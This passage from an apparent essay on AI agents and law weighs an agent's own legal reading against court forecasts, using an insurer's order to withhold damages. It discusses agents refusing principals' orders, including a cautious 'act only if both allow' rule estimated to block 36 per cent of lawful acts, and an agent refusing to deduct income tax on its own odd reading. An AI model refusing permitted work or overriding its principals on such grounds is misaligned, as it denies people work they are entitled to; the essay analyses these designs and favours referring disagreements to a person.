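3. For damages, this is usually the state where both people lived.
4. Both people lived in Kansas at the time of the crash.
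5. Kansas caps the damages.

The victim could challenge the third step by arguing that her connections with Nebraska mattered more. The fourth step is not open to serious dispute, yet nine of the 17 judges got it wrong. They said the two people lived in different states, because one of them had moved after the accident. If all nine would otherwise have applied the cap, the forecast would fall from 74 per cent to 8/23, or 35 per cent, and an agent with a 50 per cent threshold would withhold the money instead of paying it. Some of the nine might have found another reason not to apply the cap, but the percentage alone would not have revealed the mistake.

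O'Keefe and colleagues report that researchers have used such graphs to analyse US trade secret law, the ownership of wild animals and the European right to a fair trial, and are trying to combine them with language models. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) describes a related method, in which a language model predicts an outcome by simulating a debate over precedents. An opponent challenges the proponent's claim with an earlier case, and the proponent must answer with another. If the proponent cannot, the model predicts that the other side will win. The model made better predictions when it could explain its reasoning first.

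Legal arguments do not always explain decisions, however. None of the 31 judges in the war crimes experiment mentioned sympathy, although it evidently influenced them, so a forecast built only from legal arguments would have missed its influence. It is also unclear whether the reasons an AI gives are what motivate its decisions, as Posner said in an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Still, a person can show that an argument is bad whether or not it caused the decision, and this is most of what contesting a decision requires.

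An agent that only forecasts also has no basis for saying the courts are wrong. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that never contest entrenched interpretations of law would create their own problems, perhaps harder ones than rigid obedience does.

### Combining the two

An agent could use both methods, and there are several ways to handle a disagreement between them.

| Method | Moral input | Captured court | New question | Ease of checking |
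|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own reading | The AI's, wherever the wording is open | Can show that a ruling departs from the law | Gives an answer with reasons | People can inspect the argument, but may not agree on the right answer |
| Forecast alone | Mostly the judges' | Follows the court | Gives a number with little evidence behind it | Developers can score it once courts rule |
| Act only if both allow it | Either source can block an act | Can refuse abuses that the court permits | Refuses often | Developers can check each part separately |
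| Forecast vetoes unusual readings | The AI's, within limits the judges set | The court can veto a correct reading | The veto is unreliable | Developers can review the vetoes |
| A person settles disagreements | That person's | Alerts the person | Produces many referrals | Leaves a record of each disagreement |

The insurer's order shows how the combinations differ. GPT-5 applied the Kansas cap in all 50 runs of this version, so on its reading the agent may withhold the $500,000, but based on the forecast of 74 per cent, the agent should not withhold it.

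If the agent acts only when both methods allow it, it refuses the order, and the insurer loses $500,000 if the cap really applies. This rule is cautious by design. Suppose that each method alone would let through 10 per cent of unlawful acts and block 20 per cent of lawful ones. If their mistakes were independent, the two together would let through only 1 per cent of unlawful acts, but they would block

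1 − 0.8² = 0.36

or 36 per cent of lawful ones. In practice both methods learn from many of the same texts and would share some mistakes, so the second check would add less protection than this and block fewer lawful acts.

The agent could instead follow its own reading unless the forecaster gave that reading less than, say, a 10 per cent chance of acceptance in court. Six of the 23 judges (26 per cent) applied the cap, so the agent would keep its reading and withhold the money. This rule addresses the worry about radically unorthodox conclusions most directly, but it lets through even plain errors. When the accident happened in Nebraska, one of the eight Wyoming judges (12.5 per cent) made the same mistake as GPT-4.1, so the rule would allow that mistake. Raising the limit to 30 per cent would block it, but would also block the reading of South Dakota law that counted as correct in the experiment.

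The veto does the most harm when a government controls the court. In the Venezuelan example, an agent that correctly read the law as forbidding it to certify the election would have dropped that reading and obeyed the order to certify, because the forecaster would have given the reading almost no chance in court. Designers could prevent this by letting the forecast veto only readings that permit an act. But then the veto would not stop an agent that decided, against every ruling on the subject, that income tax was unconstitutional and refused to deduct it from wages.

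Averaging the two answers is simpler. If the agent's own reading puts the chance that withholding is unlawful at zero, the average with the forecast is 37 per cent. An agent with a 50 per cent threshold would withhold the money and one with a 20 per cent threshold would not. But no principle requires weighting the two answers equally, and the average does not show that they disagreed.

Referring the disagreement to a person keeps it visible. Posner favours human judgment for close calls, and the University of Chicago Law School quotes him as wanting "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". There might be few enough referrals to manage. In the war crimes experiment, GPT-4o's usual answer differed from most judges' answer in only one of the four versions. In the car case, if one sets sympathy aside, GPT-5 also differed from most judges in one version out of four. The two methods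 should disagree less often on everyday questions than on disputes that scholars chose for an experiment.

Someone other than the claims manager who gave the order should decide. The agent could pay the $250,000 that is due under both methods, and send the argument for the cap and the forecast against it to an independent lawyer and to the victim. The victim would then know which step to challenge if the insurer still refused to pay the rest.
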